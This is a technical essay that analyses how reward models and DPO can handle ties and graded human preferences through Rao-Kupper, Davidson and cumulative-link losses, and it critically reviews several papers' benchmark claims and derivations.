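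The penalty does not guarantee a finite optimal solution, although the paper claims it does. Suppose every tied pair has d = 0 and every winner leads its loser. If a developer holds c fixed and scales up only the rewards, the loss on ties stays the same, the loss on every win falls, and the penalty does not change, so the rewards can grow without limit. The same happens with the strongest grade on a longer scale, because that grade has no outer boundary. In practice, the slope of the loss for a clear win shrinks quickly and training stops after a few passes, which is probably why the rewards levelled off. A penalty on the rewards themselves would prevent this unlimited growth.

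Another drawback is that the penalty pulls c towards zero, which lowers the predicted share of ties. For example, suppose the pairs are evenly matched, half of them are tied, and the penalty, counting both −c and c, is added to the average loss. Without the penalty, the best c is 1.10 and the predicted tie rate is 50%. These fall to 0.73 and 35% at λ = 0.1, and to 0.32 and 16% at λ = 1. This may do little harm if the developer only wants a ranking. A developer who wants accurate tie probabilities could instead penalise the distance of c from a reasonable starting value.

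### Fixing the cutpoint or learning it

Chen and colleagues avoid these complications by fixing c at ln 3. They note that one could tune the value instead. If t is the tie rate for evenly matched responses, the corresponding cutpoint is

c = ln [(1 + t) / (1 − t)]

However, a dataset shows only the overall tie rate, which is lower than the rate for evenly matched pairs because it includes uneven ones. Suppose half the pairs have d = 0, the other half have d = 2, and the true c is ln 3, or about 1.10. The tie rates of the two halves are 50% and 25%, so the overall rate is about 37%, and the formula then gives c = 0.78. This is good enough as a starting value, but fixing c there would make the band of ties too narrow.

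The network cannot fully correct for a cutpoint c fixed at the wrong value. It can rescale the reward differences d, but the tie probability at d = 0 depends only on c.

Learning c solves this, and estimating one extra parameter takes little data. With 9,000 evenly matched comparisons and a 50% tie rate, the standard error of c would be about 0.014. Overfitting is a greater danger than sampling error, because a network that memorises its training answers learns a c that is too large for new pairs.

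The learned value of c also depends on which comparisons the developer kept. If the training data has no ties, every comparison pushes c down, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. On the same data, a fixed c acts as a constant margin by which the winner has to lead, and Chen and colleagues point out that their Rao-Kupper loss then coincides with ODPO, a version of DPO with an offset. If the developer adds ties, as Chen and colleagues do in their translation data, a learned c reflects that mixture rather than any annotator's habits.

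A third option is to fit the cutpoints after training, with the network frozen, but Afsharrad and colleagues predicted the strength of preferences much less accurately that way.

### One cutpoint or two

So far the boundaries have been −c and c. A developer can also learn them separately, as a lower boundary b₁ and an upper boundary b₂. With three answers this adds just one thing to the model. Let s be the midpoint of the two boundaries and c half the distance between them. Then

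P(first) = σ(d − s − c) and P(second) = σ(−d + s − c)

which is the symmetric model with d − s in place of d. The new parameter s is a constant preference for one position. If annotators favour whichever response they read first, s is negative. With s = −0.2 and c = ln 3, two equally good responses get "first" 29% of the time, "second" 21% and "equal" 50%.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove, as Agresti had argued, that the cutpoints must be symmetric if the order of the two responses has no effect. They also trained reward models with and without this constraint, using three base models and two training sets. The symmetric version had the higher overall score in 10 of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, which they interpret as evidence that human preferences are symmetric.

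That claim seems too strong. The separate version can represent every symmetric solution, the benchmarks never use the cutpoints, and three additional parameters should hardly matter in a network with billions of weights, so a gap of up to 8 percentage points is surprising. Each result comes from a single random seed, so variation between runs or less stable training of the separate cutpoints could explain much of the gap.

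Separate cutpoints also depend on the order in which the dataset stores each pair. Many preference datasets always list the winner first and do not record which response the annotator read first. Storage order does not affect the loss in a symmetric model, because swapping the responses changes d to −d and the label "second" to "first".

Separate cutpoints fail on the same data because "second" never occurs. The lower boundary therefore drifts towards minus infinity, and "equal" comes to mean only "not first". The loss for a tie then has a positive slope at every d, so training keeps lowering the score of whichever tied response the file lists first instead of bringing the two scores together.

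Shuffling the order at random prevents this, but it also erases any real effect of position that separate cutpoints could capture. Separate cutpoints are worth using only if the data preserve the order annotators saw.

It is easy to mismatch score differences and labels by accident. In describing how they fit cutpoints after training, Afsharrad and colleagues define the difference as the winner's score minus the loser's, but let the labels run from −3 to 3. Taken literally, this pairs a strong preference for the second response with a positive difference. If their code did the same, it would have corrupted the fitted cutpoints.

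### What remains after training

After training, the developer drops the cutpoint c and keeps the network, because reinforcement learning needs a score for one response at a time and c only describes how annotators compare two. The finished reward model has the same size and speed as one trained with Bradley-Terry, and ties affect it only through the learned scores.

Recording c is still worthwhile because software for reward models often converts a reward difference d into a win rate with σ(d). Under the Rao-Kupper model, that win rate is wrong, and calculating the correct one requires c.

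## Graded scales with more than three answers

Many annotation projects ask which response is better and by how much. The cumulative-link model handles this by adding cutpoints. "Equal" remains the middle interval, but the extra cutpoints divide the answers on either side into grades, which changes how the loss treats a win.

### Seven answers and six cutpoints

Suppose the scale has K grades of preference on each side of "equal". That makes 2K + 1 answers and 2K cutpoints, which under symmetry are −c_K, …, −c₁, c₁, …, c_K. Grade k in favour of the first response covers perceived differences from c_k to c_(k+1), and the strongest grade has no upper limit. So

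- P(first, grade k) = σ(d − c_k) − σ(d − c_(k+1))
- P(first, grade K) = σ(d − c_K)
- P(equal) = σ(d + c₁) − σ(d − c₁)

and replacing d by −d gives the probabilities for the second response.

The table shows this calculation for three grades with cutpoints at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to d. When the slope is negative, a training step raises d.

| Answer | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 | Slope at d = 1 |
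|---|---|---|---|---|
| First much better | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 | −0.88 |
| First better | 0.135 | 0.258 | 0.318 | −0.50 |
| First slightly better | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.107 | 0.00 |
| Equal | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.047 | 0.44 |
| Second slightly better | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.74 |
| Second better | 0.135 | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| Second much better | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

The slope of the loss with respect to d is the probability of all answers more favourable to the first response than the recorded one, minus the probability of all answers less favourable to it. For "first slightly better", the slope is zero at d = 1, the midpoint between the cutpoints 0.5 and 1.5. If the reward model scores the first response 5 above the second, the slope for that answer is 0.96, and training pulls the scores back together. A win never has this effect in Bradley-Terry or the three-answer model.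 On a graded scale, every answer except the strongest on each side has a finite reward difference at which its loss is lowest, as a tie does.

Grades also make each comparison more informative. The expected square of the slope, called the Fisher information, measures how precisely one comparison determines d. At d = 1 it is 0.20 for a forced choice between two answers, 0.25 for three answers with c = 0.5, and 0.32 for the seven answers above. Observing the annotator's perceived difference directly would give 0.33. So if annotators follow the model and the cutpoints are known, one seven-answer comparison gives about as much information about d as 1.3 three-answer comparisons.

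The cutpoints are still the same for every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a version that relaxes this by dividing both d and the cutpoints by a noise scale q for each prompt. With three answers and c = ln 3, evenly matched responses tie 50% of the time at q = 1, 80% at q = ½ and 27% at q = 2. This model could come closer to fitting both the near-copies that mostly tie and the blunt and gentle answers that never do, if the two pairs belong to different prompts. The researchers don't train it, however. In their experiments, they learn q for a version of DPO that leaves out ties, and they have to predict q from features of the prompt because nearly every HelpSteer2 prompt has only one pair of responses.

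### The all-threshold loss

With seven answers, the all-threshold loss has six terms for every comparison: −ln σ(d − b) for each cutpoint b below the recorded answer and −ln σ(b − d) for each cutpoint above it.

If the answers are numbered from −3 to 3, with "equal" at 0, the slope of the all-threshold loss is the average answer that the cumulative-link model predicts minus the recorded answer. At d = 1 the predicted average is 0.84, so the slope is 0.84 for a tie and 3.84 for "second much better" (−3). The likelihood's slopes for the same two answers are 0.44 and 0.98. They cannot exceed 1 on any scale.

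If annotators follow the model, both losses are lowest at the true d and the true cutpoints. But a careless "much better" for the wrong response produces a gradient about four times as large under the all-threshold loss, so the likelihood is the safer choice for crowd-sourced grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues use both losses but number the cutpoints inconsistently. Their probability formula matches the one above, but their all-threshold formula places each grade in favour of the first response one interval too low. As a result, "first slightly better" and "equal" have the same loss, and no grade occupies the interval above the highest cutpoint. The proof of their symmetry theorem has the same shift. This is probably only a notation error, but code that followed the formula would have trained half of the slight preferences as ties.

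### Margins, weights and graded soft labels

Most developers who use grades adjust the Bradley-Terry loss by hand instead. Afsharrad and colleagues compare their own losses with three such adjustments, shown below for a pair in which the first response won. The values run from the strongest grade to the weakest.

| Adjustment | Loss | Values | A recorded tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (Llama 2) | −ln σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | Has no winner to lead by m |
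| Scaling (HelpSteer2) | −m ln σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 | Drops out if its weight is 0 |
| Graded soft label (Apple) | −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | Fits naturally, with p = 0.5 |

A margin of c_K gives exactly the ordinal loss for the strongest grade. For weaker grades, the margin loss keeps the lower boundary but omits the upper one, so it treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues make the same point about margins in DPO, where the loss models the probability that the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, not the probability that the annotator chooses that grade. Margins therefore push rewards further apart. If 73% of annotators prefer the first response and every annotator chooses a grade with a margin of 1, the rewards differ by 1 under Bradley-Terry and by 1.65 under the margin loss. Llama 2's weakest grade, "negligibly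 better", has a margin of zero, so a near-tie gets the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the rewards apart as it would for any other win.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced scaling, compare it to training the reward model on the clearer pairs more often. With scaling, the best fit to a single pair is the log odds of the weighted wins. In the seven-answer example with a true d of 1, scaling gives an estimate of 1.40, while discarding both the ties and the grades gives 1.23. Discarding ties already overestimates d, and the weights increase the error.

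Soft labels behave more like the cumulative-link model, since the loss for a label of p is lowest at a specific reward difference, ln(p/(1 − p)). Apple's four values correspond to differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. But the developer has to choose these values, and they are correct only if 95% of the population favours a response that one annotator calls much better, with corresponding percentages for the lower grades.

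Afsharrad and colleagues object that all three adjustments lack a model of how people assign grades and need values set by hand. Learned cutpoints address both objections, although the penalty on them still needs tuning.

### Benchmark results

The main experiment trained and tested reward models in 12 settings, which combine three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B), two training datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). RM-Bench is built around subtle errors and differences in style. The table gives each method's mean over the six settings on each benchmark, and the number of settings out of 12 in which it had the best average.

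| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, symmetric cutpoints | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Scaling | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| All-threshold, separate cutpoints | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |
| Likelihood, separate cutpoints | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Graded soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |

The paper reports that its ordinal methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines", and that the symmetric likelihood beats every baseline by 2–5% on average. The 2–5% figure is about right, since over both benchmarks the symmetric likelihood leads scaling by 1.8 percentage points, margins by 2.0 and soft labels by 4.3. The claim of consistency is too strong. At least one hand-made adjustment beats the symmetric likelihood in 5 of the 12 settings, and the other two ordinal methods are on average worse than both scaling and margins.

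The symmetric likelihood beats the version with separate cutpoints by 3.5 points, nearly twice its lead over scaling, although the symmetry constraint should make little difference. The all-threshold loss, which also has separate cutpoints here, beats the likelihood with separate cutpoints in all six HelpSteer2 settings but loses to it in all six HelpSteer3 settings. No theory predicts this reversal. The 12 settings also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because each method produced only six trained models, each from a single random seed.

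The paper contains two RM-Bench results for the symmetric Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. The totals are close, at 65.1% and 65.4%, but accuracy on the hard items is 48.7% in one and 41.8% in the other. Training length may explain the gap, since the second result appears with experiments that used five passes over the data instead of eight. Whatever the cause, a single score from these models can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the loss.

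### Altered labels and the size of errors

Afsharrad and colleagues also retrained the symmetric Llama model on deliberately corrupted HelpSteer2 labels. In one series they moved labels up or down by one grade with equal probability, and in the other they replaced labels with random ones. The table shows average RewardBench scores.

| Labels altered | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
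| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

They conclude that performance with 25% random labels "matches the clean baseline". That holds on RM-Bench, where the scores are 65.5% and 65.4%, but the model lost 3.9 points on RewardBench. A random label favours the wrong response three times in seven, so the random labels reversed about 11% of the decisive comparisons.

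Moving labels by one grade does much less harm, which the paper attributes to the learned cutpoints absorbing systematic errors. But the errors were not systematic, because each label was as likely to move up as down. A simpler explanation is that moving by one grade never reverses a winner, since "slightly better" becomes either "better" or "equal". Plain Bradley-Terry or scaling might have held up equally well, but the test included neither.

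In the last row, where every label moves, every original tie becomes a slight preference for a randomly chosen side, and about half of the slight preferences become ties. The reward model still scored as well as with clean labels, so its RewardBench accuracy apparently did not depend on which pairs were labeled "equal". In the same column, accuracy rose 3.8 points when the share of altered labels went from 75% to 100%. Altering more labels can hardly have helped, so most of this rise is presumably noise, and it is twice the symmetric likelihood's lead over scaling.

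Their most striking result is that the ordinal loss made errors much smaller as well as fewer. On RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the symmetric ordinal likelihood 282. In the pairs Bradley-Terry got wrong, the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one by 3.827 on average and by as much as 20. Under the ordinal loss, the average gap was 0.501 and none exceeded 2.5. They infer that the ordinal model makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

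But these leads are in reward units, and the two reward models may not share a scale. The ordinal loss included a penalty on the cutpoints that keeps rewards small, and Bradley-Terry had no such penalty. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6 without changing any ranking. These figures nearly match the ordinal results, so a difference in scale could explain all of the improvement in severity. A fairer measure would divide the average lead in wrongly ranked pairs by the average lead in correctly ranked pairs.

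The drop from 433 errors to 282 is the better evidence for grades, because rescaling cannot explain it. But 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 items is an accuracy of 90.6%, which seems high given the main results, where the symmetric Llama model scores 94.1% for chat, 72.8% for hard chat, 89.7% for safety and 80.4% for reasoning. RewardBench gives mathematics extra weight in the reasoning score, which may explain part of the gap.

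### How much of this is about ties

Removing ties cuts HelpSteer2's training comparisons by 22.0% and HelpSteer3's by 5.6%, from 38,459 to 36,299, according to counts from Khorasani and colleagues. In both datasets, the ties come from averaging forced choices. Three annotators who agree on the winner always average at least 1, so every tie reflects a disagreement about which response was better. The middle interval in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiments therefore represents split votes, and its cutpoints describe rounded averages rather than one person's threshold for noticing a difference.

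None of their results isolates the effect of including ties. The main tables include no plain Bradley-Terry, three-answer Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, and no ordinal model trained without ties. They report that the symmetric model predicts the exact grade for about 55% of HelpSteer3's validation pairs, but don't break this down by answer. They also list no margin, weight or soft label for ties in the three hand-made adjustments. If those baselines skipped ties, the ordinal models had 28% more HelpSteer2 comparisons to learn from, which may explain some of their lead.

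If ties had a large effect, the ordinal loss should have a larger advantage on HelpSteer2, where the share of ties is four times as high as on HelpSteer3. The symmetric likelihood scores 2.0 points higher than margins on HelpSteer2 and 2.1 points higher on HelpSteer3. Its lead over scaling is 2.2 points on HelpSteer2 and 1.4 on HelpSteer3. With so few runs, and two datasets that also differ in size and content, these results show no clear effect of ties in either direction.

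### The case for reducing grades to a winner

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, argue that throwing the grades away can produce a more accurate ranking. In the logistic version of their model, annotators pick the first response with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(d), and then choose a strength from a distribution that is the same for every pair:

P(first, grade k) = σ(d) × w_k

where the shares w₁ to w_K add up to 1. The model has no "equal" answer. Given the winner, the strength does not depend on d, so it contains no information about how far apart the responses are.

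The graded count ranks items by the sum of the signed strengths each receives, and the binary count ranks them by wins minus losses. Both recover the true order with enough data, but the strengths add noise to the graded count. As the number of comparisons per pair grows, the binary count's error rate becomes negligible relative to the graded count's.

Suppose d = 1 and annotators choose strength 1 in half of cases, 2 in a third and 3 in a sixth. By the paper's formulas, the graded count then needs about 25% more comparisons than the binary count to be equally reliable. With three grades and the same d, the extra number needed can reach 42%. It is largest when annotators use only the weakest and strongest grades, in certain proportions.

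Simulations from the same model agree with the theory. With 40 items, four grades and 50 to 500 comparisons per pair, the binary count misranked fewer pairs in every case. With only two items, the graded count was more accurate until the number of comparisons passed a threshold. One reason is that the researchers treat a count of zero, meaning an exactly even split, as a failure, and this is more common with binary votes.

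They also tested both counts on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, using the difference between a user's ratings of two films as the strength and dropping equal ratings. The binary count better predicted which film other users preferred, but this may have little to do with their model. A user who rates everything either 1 or 5 influences the graded count much more than a cautious user does, while the binary count weights them equally.

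The result depends on strength being unrelated to d. To motivate the model, the authors show that large margins are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, MovieLens and UltraFeedback. This supports shares that decline as the margin grows, but not the same shares for every pair. In the seven-answer example, "much better" makes up 19% of the first response's wins at d = 1 and 54% at d = 3. Lopsided basketball scores are probably also more common when a strong team plays a weak one.

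HelpSteer3 data seem to contradict Xu, Zhang and Wang's model, under which the strength of annotators' preferences should make no difference to how often another annotator agrees with them. Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator's judgement at a time and looked at cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on a winner. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their preferences were weak and 100% of the time when they were stronger.

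Filtering may have produced this pattern. The published counts are exactly consistent with three judgements for each pair used. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA discarded a pair if the three judgements it averaged were more than two points apart. If it filtered HelpSteer3 in the same way, a dissenting judgement could remain only when the other two were both "slightly better", and agreement in the stronger groups would have to be 100%.

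HelpSteer2's separate ratings of each response provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale for 93.4% of strong preferences, and most often by one point for slight preferences. The same people supplied both judgements, so the two may share errors, but such close agreement would be unlikely if preference strength were unrelated to the responses.

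Grades would not necessarily harm a reward model even if Xu, Zhang and Wang's model were true. For a win by the first response, the negative log-likelihood under their model is −ln σ(d) − ln w_k, and the second term does not involve d. The strengths would therefore not affect training by likelihood, which would give the same rewards as Bradley-Terry. The harm comes from adding up the strengths, and the nearest equivalent in reward modelling is scaling, which multiplies each loss by its grade. A cumulative-link loss would also model such data incorrectly, because it assumes that strength reflects d.

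The theory is compatible with Liu, Pan and colleagues' proof that finer labels never make it easier for a network to fit noise, because their setting produces coarse labels by rounding fine ones at random, which adds noise. Xu, Zhang and Wang instead remove noise by keeping the winner and dropping the noisy label for how strongly it was preferred.

Keeping the grades slightly improved results in most experiments on neural networks. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the HelpSteer2 comparisons without ties. Plain Bradley-Terry and margins both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and scaling reached 92.7%. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, plain Bradley-Terry reached 92.7%, margins 93.0% and scaling 93.7%. Khorasani and colleagues compared DPO with and without margins based on the grades, also without ties, and had a reward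 model judge the responses on 800 prompts. DPO with margins won 50.6% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model, which is no better than chance, and 54.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

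## Experiments with win, tie and loss labels

The experiments on graded scales mix the effect of ties with that of the other grades. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 come closer to isolating the effect of ties, because their data contain only wins, losses and ties. They mainly use DPO, so d is usually the implicit reward difference. In all three, the tie labels come from automatic scoring or language models, not from people who could answer "equal".

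### Translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues posted their comparison in 2024 and published an extended version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with the Rao-Kupper model to get DPO-RK, and with Davidson's model to get DPO-D. The first experiments cover translation, using data from the WMT and IWSLT competitions, and summarization, using TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. On such tasks, a language model easily produces many responses of similar quality.

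To build the ties, Chen and colleagues took eight sampled responses to the same input and paired the two with the closest scores. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so the scores in the closest pair are usually very close. Ties labeled by people include many more borderline cases. The other half of the data consists of clear preferences, the kind of pair developers normally use for DPO.

The researchers fixed the parameters at ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, which gives evenly matched responses a 50% probability of a tie in each model. That is too low for these data, where the closest pair always counts as a tie. But because the labels follow this rule so consistently, a learned tie parameter would tend to grow without limit, which is a decent reason to fix it.

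They trained plain DPO on the clear pairs alone, and trained plain DPO and both variants on the clear and tied pairs together. Plain DPO has no third outcome, so its loss counts a tied pair as a win for one side. For each method they tried several values of β and plotted task performance against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which measures how far training has moved the model's response probabilities. This is fairer than comparing single runs, because a method can often score better by moving further from the reference model.

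Adding ties made plain DPO worse on the task. Changes in training on Chinese-to-English translation may explain this. Without ties, the reward differences on the training pairs grew, the loss fell, and the updates became smaller after about 500 batches. With ties, the differences on pairs with a clear preference grew much less, and the loss fell on those pairs but rose on tied pairs. The updates stayed large because a tie recorded as a win still pushes the scores apart when they are equal (d = 0).

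DPO-RK and DPO-D did not show this drop with the same ties in their training data. In these first experiments, on translation and summarization, both reached about the same task performance as plain DPO trained without ties, with a smaller divergence from the reference model. At a given divergence, they performed better.

### How ties limit drift

Plain DPO also stayed closer to its reference model when the data included ties. Chen and colleagues explain this with the theory of the ideal DPO policy, the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. That policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e^(d/β). If annotators prefer the first response with probability p, the best d is ln [p/(1 − p)], so the factor is

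[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

With p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. No real training run reaches that value, but the loss keeps pushing the model toward it. For a tie, p is 0.5 and the factor is exactly 1, so the loss is lowest when the model keeps the odds it started with.

Ties constrain only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Training could make both responses a hundred times less probable without changing d, so ties do not prevent every kind of drift. Raising β also keeps the model near its reference, but it does so on all pairs, including those where the model should change. Ties limit changes in the odds only on pairs where such changes would not help, which may be why the variants performed better than plain DPO at equal divergence.

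### Reward differences on unseen pairs

The researchers then measured reward differences on new Chinese-to-English pairs made from the 2018 WMT test set. The table gives their mean and standard deviation at β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
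| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A model trained without ties typically scores the two translations in a tied pair about 13 points apart. Under Bradley-Terry, that difference means odds of more than 400,000 to one in favor of the higher-scoring translation. The paper's plot of predicted probabilities shows the same pattern, with most tied pairs near 0 or 1.

Training on ties shrinks these differences. The paper describes the three models trained on ties as similar, with reasonably small standard deviations, but on tied pairs the standard deviation under plain DPO is more than twice that under DPO-D and almost four times that under DPO-RK.

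The researchers converted the differences into answers by choosing the most probable outcome under each tie model. With the fixed parameters, the Rao-Kupper rule gives a tie when d is within 0.85 of zero, and the Davidson rule gives one when d is within 1.39 of zero.

| Rule | Training | Clear pairs, β = 0.1 | Tied pairs, β = 0.1 | Overall, β = 0.1 | Overall, β = 0.5 | Overall, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
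| Rao-Kupper | DPO, clear only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO, with ties | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Rao-Kupper | DPO-RK, with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 58.5% |
| Davidson | DPO, clear only | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% | 57.4% | 53.6% |
| Davidson | DPO, with ties | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Davidson | DPO-D, with ties | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% | 66.8% | 62.7% |

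Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on clear and tied pairs, so always answering "tie" would score 50%. Against that baseline, the best results at β = 0.1 are respectable, but some at β = 1 are close to worthless. Accuracy falls as β rises for every method, which the researchers take as a sign that strong regularisation hinders ranking.

Part of the apparent benefit of tie-aware training comes from the choice of threshold. Plain DPO with ties gains 4 points at β = 0.1 when the Davidson rule replaces the Rao-Kupper rule, with no retraining. The switch also takes it from predicting too few ties to predicting too many, so a threshold between the two rules' values of 0.85 and 1.39 might suit it better. DPO-D leads plain DPO by only 2.8 points when plain DPO uses the better of the two rules. A developer should fit the threshold on held-out data before concluding that one loss is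 better than another for recognising ties.

Together, the two tables show how large the errors on tied pairs are, which the average accuracy does not. For plain DPO with ties, 82.8% of the tied pairs have a reward difference within 1.39 of zero. The standard deviation can reach 4.8 only if the remaining 17.2% are about 11 points from zero, which is as large as the difference for an overwhelming win. The same calculation for DPO-D puts the misclassified ties only about 3 points from zero. In reinforcement learning, a few false differences of 11 points could do more damage than many of 3 points.

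### Davidson's loss as a soft label in disguise

One alternative to DPO-RK and DPO-D is to keep plain DPO and give each tie a soft label of 0.5. Chen and colleagues do not list this among their four training set-ups, but DPO-D with ν = 1 is almost the same method.

With this value of ν, Davidson's model matches two independent Bradley-Terry judges who each see half the reward difference, so its losses are:

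- for "first", −2 ln σ(d/2)
- for "equal", −ln σ(d/2) − ln σ(−d/2) − ln 2

If the binary loss with soft labels uses d/2 instead of d, the loss is −ln σ(d/2) for a win and −½ ln σ(d/2) − ½ ln σ(−d/2) for a tie. Doubling both gives Davidson's losses, except for the constant ln 2, which doesn't affect training.

In DPO, halving d is the same as halving β, so DPO-D with ν = 1 and β = 0.1 is soft-label DPO with β = 0.05 and the loss doubled. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the doubling. The equivalence also holds for a separately trained reward model. At its optimum, Davidson's loss with ν = 1 gives the same ranking as a soft-label Bradley-Terry loss, with reward differences exactly twice as large. The equivalence fails if ν has any other value or is learned during training.

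This makes the comparison between DPO-D and plain DPO easier to interpret. Both are binary losses trained on the same pairs, but DPO-D counts a tie as half a win for each side, while plain DPO counts it as a whole win for one. Their scales also differ, which halving DPO-D's values roughly corrects. On clear pairs, DPO-D's halved average difference is 2.3, against 2.4 for plain DPO with ties. The figures are 2.4 and 2.3 at β = 0.5, and 2.45 and 2.5 at β = 1. This match is partly luck, since halving also changes the effective β, but plain DPO's averages barely change with β. On tied pairs, DPO-D's halved standard deviation is 1.0, against 4.8 for plain DPO.

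The two methods thus seem to learn much the same from clear pairs, and most of the difference on ties comes from labeling one of the tied responses as the winner. If those winners were chosen at random, the harm would have to come from noise in the individual labels. If the slightly higher-scoring response were always chosen, plain DPO would also be learning from score gaps too small to mean much.

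DPO-RK has no such equivalent among binary losses without an offset.

### The later tests on translation and arithmetic

In the extended version, the tie-aware variants scored higher than DPO. One test uses ALMA-R-Preference, a set of translation comparisons, and counts a pair as a tie when automatic metrics disagree on the ranking. Chen and colleagues report that the tie-aware variants translated Chinese to English better than DPO on all metrics. For each method, they took the best result from five values of β between 0.1 and 0.9, so looking only at the better of the two variants compares the best of ten runs with DPO's best of five.

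This experiment compares plain DPO trained on clear pairs with DPO-RK and DPO-D trained on both clear and tied pairs. It doesn't include plain DPO trained on both, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the extra pairs and how much from the new losses. A tie also means something different here than in the first experiments, where the two responses had nearly equal scores. Here, each response may be clearly better by one standard and worse by another.

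The other test uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers 70.9% of the test problems correctly. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each training problem and, when all eight were correct, recorded a random pair as a tie. After one pass of training, the variants did better than DPO, which the researchers attribute to "Higher Preservation of Correctness".

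The theory of the ideal policy fits this result. The ties come only from problems that the model already solves reliably, and training on them encourages it to keep the odds between its solutions unchanged. A clear pair presumably sets a correct solution against an incorrect one, so a problem with eight correct solutions cannot supply one. DPO without ties would then receive no examples from these problems, and nothing in its data would discourage the model from getting worse at them. The variants with ties differ from DPO in both their loss and the number of problems they train on. A useful control would be plain DPO with an extra penalty for drifting on the solved problems. If that preserved just as many correct answers, the tie model would be only one convenient way of using the solved problems.

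### TODO on UltraFeedback

Guo and colleagues presented TODO at ICLR 2025. It uses the Rao-Kupper probabilities inside DPO, as DPO-RK does, but with a smaller threshold, α = 0.5. They started from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B already fine-tuned on UltraChat conversations. They drew training sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties, and trained for three passes.

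The training set stays the same size, so at 30% ties, 6,000 tied pairs replace clear preferences. A pair is tied if both responses have the same quality score, a weighted combination of GPT-4's grades for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and calibration (how well the response expresses its uncertainty). Two responses can have the same score but different grades, for instance if one is more helpful and the other more honest.

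The main test is whether the trained model ranks the better response higher, on 1,500 UltraFeedback pairs without ties and on RewardBench. Guo and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the right winner is the most probable outcome. At α = 0.5 a tie is never the most probable outcome, so this rule doesn't penalise TODO for allowing ties, and the result depends only on the sign of d for both methods. At α = 0.8 the winner would also need a lead of at least 0.28.

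They report that TODO was consistently more accurate than DPO on both test sets. The axes of their charts run from about 70% to 76%, so the lead can be only a few points. With 1,500 test pairs and an accuracy of 74%, the standard error is about 1.1 points for each model, not counting variation between training runs. A consistent lead across two base models and several mixtures is better evidence than a single gap of that size, but the effect is still small. The UltraFeedback test pairs include no ties, so accuracy on them does not show whether TODO recognises ties.

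Guo and colleagues also report that TODO did better on MT Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions, and on six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored the MT Bench answers, and GPT-4 had supplied the training grades. A model that more precisely learns the preferences in GPT-4's grades will therefore do well on MT Bench even if people don't prefer its answers.

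TODO also beat DPO on data without ties, which is the most informative result about where the gain comes from. Without ties, the tie loss never applies, and the loss for a win, −ln σ(d − α), is DPO with a constant offset. The offset makes the gradient from a win 24% larger at d = 0 and up to 65% larger when d is large. Stronger updates on every pair might have a similar effect, so a fair baseline would be plain DPO with its learning rate and β tuned separately. Guo and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods.

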